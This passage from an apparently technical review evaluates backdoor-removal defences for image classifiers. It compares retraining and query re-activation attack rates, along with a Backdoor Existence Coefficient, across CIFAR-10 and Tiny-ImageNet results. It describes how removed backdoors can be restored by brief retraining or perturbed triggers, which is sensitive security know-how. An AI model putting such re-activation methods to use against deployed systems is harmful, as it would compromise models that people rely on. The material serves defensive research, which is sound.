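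In the two-feature model, if the weight on the ordinary evidence stays at −1 and training has reduced the trigger's weight from 3 to 0.5, an image with the full trigger scores −0.5. The model already labels this image correctly, so an ordinary gradient step of size 1 lowers the trigger's weight by only 0.38. With $\rho=1$, PAM computes the gradient at a trigger weight of 1.5, where the trigger still works, and uses it to lower the actual weight by 0.62.

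PAM's average R-ASR on the four CIFAR-10 attacks was 4.55%, and the repair lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet the average R-ASR was 7.48%, although the paper's text gives a figure below 4.5% for all three datasets.

A larger $\rho$ makes the repair more lasting but reduces clean accuracy. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set threshold, which a defender can check without the trigger. However, the $\rho$ in their CIFAR-10 results depends on the attack, as BI-BAU's settings do. They use 0.5 for Blended and ISSBA, and 0.9 for the other two.

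### Results on ten attacks

Zhu and colleagues ran both tests on the eight attacks from their main comparison and on Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. The table gives average percentages for a ResNet-18.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 R-ASR | CIFAR-10 Q-ASR | Tiny-ImageNet R-ASR | Tiny-ImageNet Q-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 77.73 | 45.74 | 85.51 | 59.12 |
| BTI-DBF | 68.33 | 56.19 | 75.95 | 33.75 |
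| RNP | 52.98 | 44.84 | 37.94 | 26.66 |
| ANP | 51.35 | 44.99 | 82.03 | 50.82 |
| PAM | 45.18 | 30.72 | 64.61 | 37.49 |
| BI-BAU (T) | 16.74 | 6.53 | 13.53 | 4.68 |
| BI-BAU (U) | 12.48 | 5.75 | 31.91 | 7.43 |
| Real trigger | 10.04 | 1.47 | 4.24 | 0.41 |

SAU is the clearest example of a low ASR overstating how well a backdoor was removed. Only BI-BAU and the real-trigger baseline had a lower average ASR on CIFAR-10, but SAU had the highest R-ASR. On BadNets, its ASR was 3.00% and its R-ASR was 96.90%. BI-BAU's advantage is consistent with its ablation, in which the terms meant to remove the backdoor accounted for most of the drop in R-ASR.

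PAM did much worse here than in its own paper. On BadNets its R-ASR was 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in the earlier table. The higher 10% poisoning rate can't explain this, since Min and colleagues got 1.47% at that rate. Zhu and colleagues blame BTI-DBF's recovered triggers, which are unreliable for entangled attacks. That fits PAM's R-ASR of 82.50% on Refool and 72.66% on Narcissus, but not the BadNets result, because BTI-DBF recovers that trigger well. A different $\rho$ or a harsher retraining test may be responsible.

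On CIFAR-10, the average R-ASR of untargeted BI-BAU seems to come within 2.5 points of that of fine-tuning on the real trigger. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that BI-BAU removes the backdoor almost completely. But two attacks, Refool (70.80%) and ISSBA (26.10%), account for nearly all of the real trigger's average. Over the other eight attacks, the real trigger averages 0.4% and BI-BAU 13.3%. BI-BAU's highest figures are 33.77% on SIG and 20.92% on Narcissus.

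On Tiny-ImageNet, retraining restored much of the backdoor after untargeted BI-BAU. The attack success rate after retraining (R-ASR) was 96.72% for SIG and 66.68% for Narcissus. With targeted BI-BAU, the rates were 65.90% and 1.18%, so knowing the target class helped. Removing the backdoor by fine-tuning on the real trigger reduced both rates to 0.00%. However, an attacker without access to the weights would have gained far less from SIG after untargeted BI-BAU, since the success rate for that kind of attack (Q-ASR) was only 13.95%.

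Results were also mixed for the CIFAR-10 vision transformer. The average R-ASR was 18.45% for targeted BI-BAU and 19.30% for the untargeted version. The untargeted version's highest R-ASR was 54.98%, on BadNets, which is usually the easiest attack to remove.

### Finding a remnant or teaching the backdoor afresh

In the four attacks that Min and colleagues tested, models that had never been backdoored kept a low attack success rate (ASR) after retraining. Models repaired by I-BAU, BTI-DBF or ANP had a much higher ASR after retraining, which is strong evidence that these defences did not fully remove the backdoor.

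The low figures for clean models depended on retraining with few triggered images. Min and colleagues kept the number small because, they warn, a larger one would have raised a clean model's attack success rate substantially. Even so, the retraining taught the clean model a little of the Blended backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues state that clean models resist the retraining but give no figures. Min's team published clean-model results for four attacks, which include only three of the ten that Zhu's team used. Zhu's team also describes mixing in clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, compared with 2% in the original test. If the 0.02% isn't a misprint, triggered images made up a much larger share of the retraining data, and the earlier clean-model results may not apply even to those three attacks.

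This makes the 70.80% on Refool hard to interpret. Fine-tuning on the real trigger may have left part of the backdoor in place, or a few images may be enough to teach any model this trigger. The second explanation is less likely, because the same retraining produced only 11.60% after untargeted BI-BAU and 26.98% after RNP. It is still possible, because BI-BAU trains the model to resist perturbations and RNP removes neurons, and either might make a model slower to learn a new trigger.

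For SIG on Tiny-ImageNet, the evidence for a remnant is clearer. The model repaired with the real trigger stayed at 0.00%, so the retraining doesn't implant SIG in every model. Unlike a clean model, that model had already been trained to ignore the trigger, but this seems to matter little, because the two controls in the CIFAR-10 table above average 2.2% and 2.7% after retraining. Still, an entangled trigger shares features with the target class, so a clean model may already be partway to learning it. A control on a never-backdoored model therefore matters most for these attacks, but none of them has one.

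Another re-activation test shows why results on purified models should be compared with results on clean ones. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024; a different Zhu from the one behind BI-BAU) measure how often one small change to the trigger makes it work again. They assume an attacker who can read the purified model's weights but not change them. Across seven attacks and six defences on CIFAR-10, the changed trigger worked on 93.92% of images. The same procedure worked on 85.00% of images when applied to clean models, so the high rate on purified models is by itself weak evidence that the backdoor survived. For an attacker who can only query the model, the rates were 59.93% on purified models and 56.98% on clean ones.

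On CIFAR-10, most of the attack's success comes from image classifiers' ordinary vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Its success rate on models repaired by I-BAU was 84.77%, no higher than on clean models. Tiny-ImageNet gave stronger evidence that backdoors survive, with the attack succeeding 71.04% of the time on purified models and 39.76% on clean ones.

The first version of Min and colleagues' query test also fooled clean models. They then added a penalty for perturbations that fool the model repaired using the real trigger, and the revised test had little effect on clean models. The penalty makes Q-ASR more specific to the backdoor, but it also makes the low results for clean models partly a result of the test's design.

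### The Backdoor Existence Coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu also propose a way to look for a remnant inside the network without trying to restore the backdoor. The Backdoor Existence Coefficient (BEC) compares three models: the backdoored one ($B$), the purified one ($P$) and a clean one ($C$). The calculation has three steps:

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose output changes most when the trigger is added to an image.
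2. Run triggered images through all three models and record the outputs of those neurons. For each layer $l$, compute the similarity $S_{P,B}^{(l)}$ between the purified and backdoored models' outputs, and the similarity $S_{C,B}^{(l)}$ between the clean and backdoored models' outputs. The measure is centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when the two sets of outputs have the same structure.
3. Rescale each layer so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model 1, then average over the $L$ layers:

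$$\text{BEC} = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{S_{P,B}^{(l)}-S_{C,B}^{(l)}}{1-S_{C,B}^{(l)}}.$$

If the similarity in some layer is 0.4 for the clean model and 0.7 for the purified model, that layer contributes $0.3/0.6=0.5$. The calculation requires triggered images and a clean model, so it is useful to researchers but not to a defender.

Zhu, Liang and Wu give the range of BEC as 0 to 1, but it can be negative. If the purified model's similarity in the example were 0.1, the layer would contribute −0.5. Zhu and colleagues therefore pass the coefficient through a sigmoid,

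$$\sigma(\text{BEC})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(\text{BEC}-0.5)}},$$

and use only the last ten convolutional layers of the ResNet-18. On this scale a clean model scores about 0.12 and the backdoored model about 0.88. The table gives averages over the seven attacks for which they report the coefficient, with the average R-ASR on the same attacks.

| Defence | Rescaled BEC | R-ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.485 | 44.1% |
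| BTI-DBF | 0.136 | 71.2% |
| SAU | 0.115 | 80.4% |
| BI-BAU (U) | 0.108 | 9.6% |

SAU and BI-BAU have almost the same BEC, close to a clean model's, but SAU's R-ASR is eight times BI-BAU's on these attacks and six times over all ten. ANP has a much higher BEC than SAU but a lower R-ASR. The contrast is clearest on BadNets, where ANP has a BEC of 0.617 and an R-ASR of 3.60%, compared with 0.173 and 96.90% for SAU.

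In the original paper, BEC correlated strongly with the success of the modified trigger for most attacks. However, each correlation was based on six defences, most of which had similar success rates, and modified triggers also work on most images in clean CIFAR-10 models. The results are therefore weak evidence that BEC can predict whether retraining would restore a backdoor.

BEC and R-ASR can disagree because BEC describes the outputs of selected neurons with the current weights, while R-ASR depends on how those outputs change when the weights move. A repair can change the outputs greatly and still leave weights from which a few training steps restore the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that SAU and I-BAU score low on BEC because their objectives resemble adversarial training. Adversarial training changes a network's features broadly, so it could lower the similarity to the backdoored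 model without specifically removing the backdoor.

Scores below 0.12 support this explanation. BI-BAU's 0.014 on IAD corresponds to an unscaled BEC of about −0.56, so the purified model is less like the backdoored one than a clean model is. This difference doesn't mean it is cleaner than a clean model. Zhu and colleagues conclude from the BEC results that BI-BAU's models are closer to the clean model than those of other defences, but the formula doesn't compare the purified model with the clean one. Testing their conclusion would also require the similarity between those two models, $S_{P,C}^{(l)}$, which they could have computed from the same recorded outputs.
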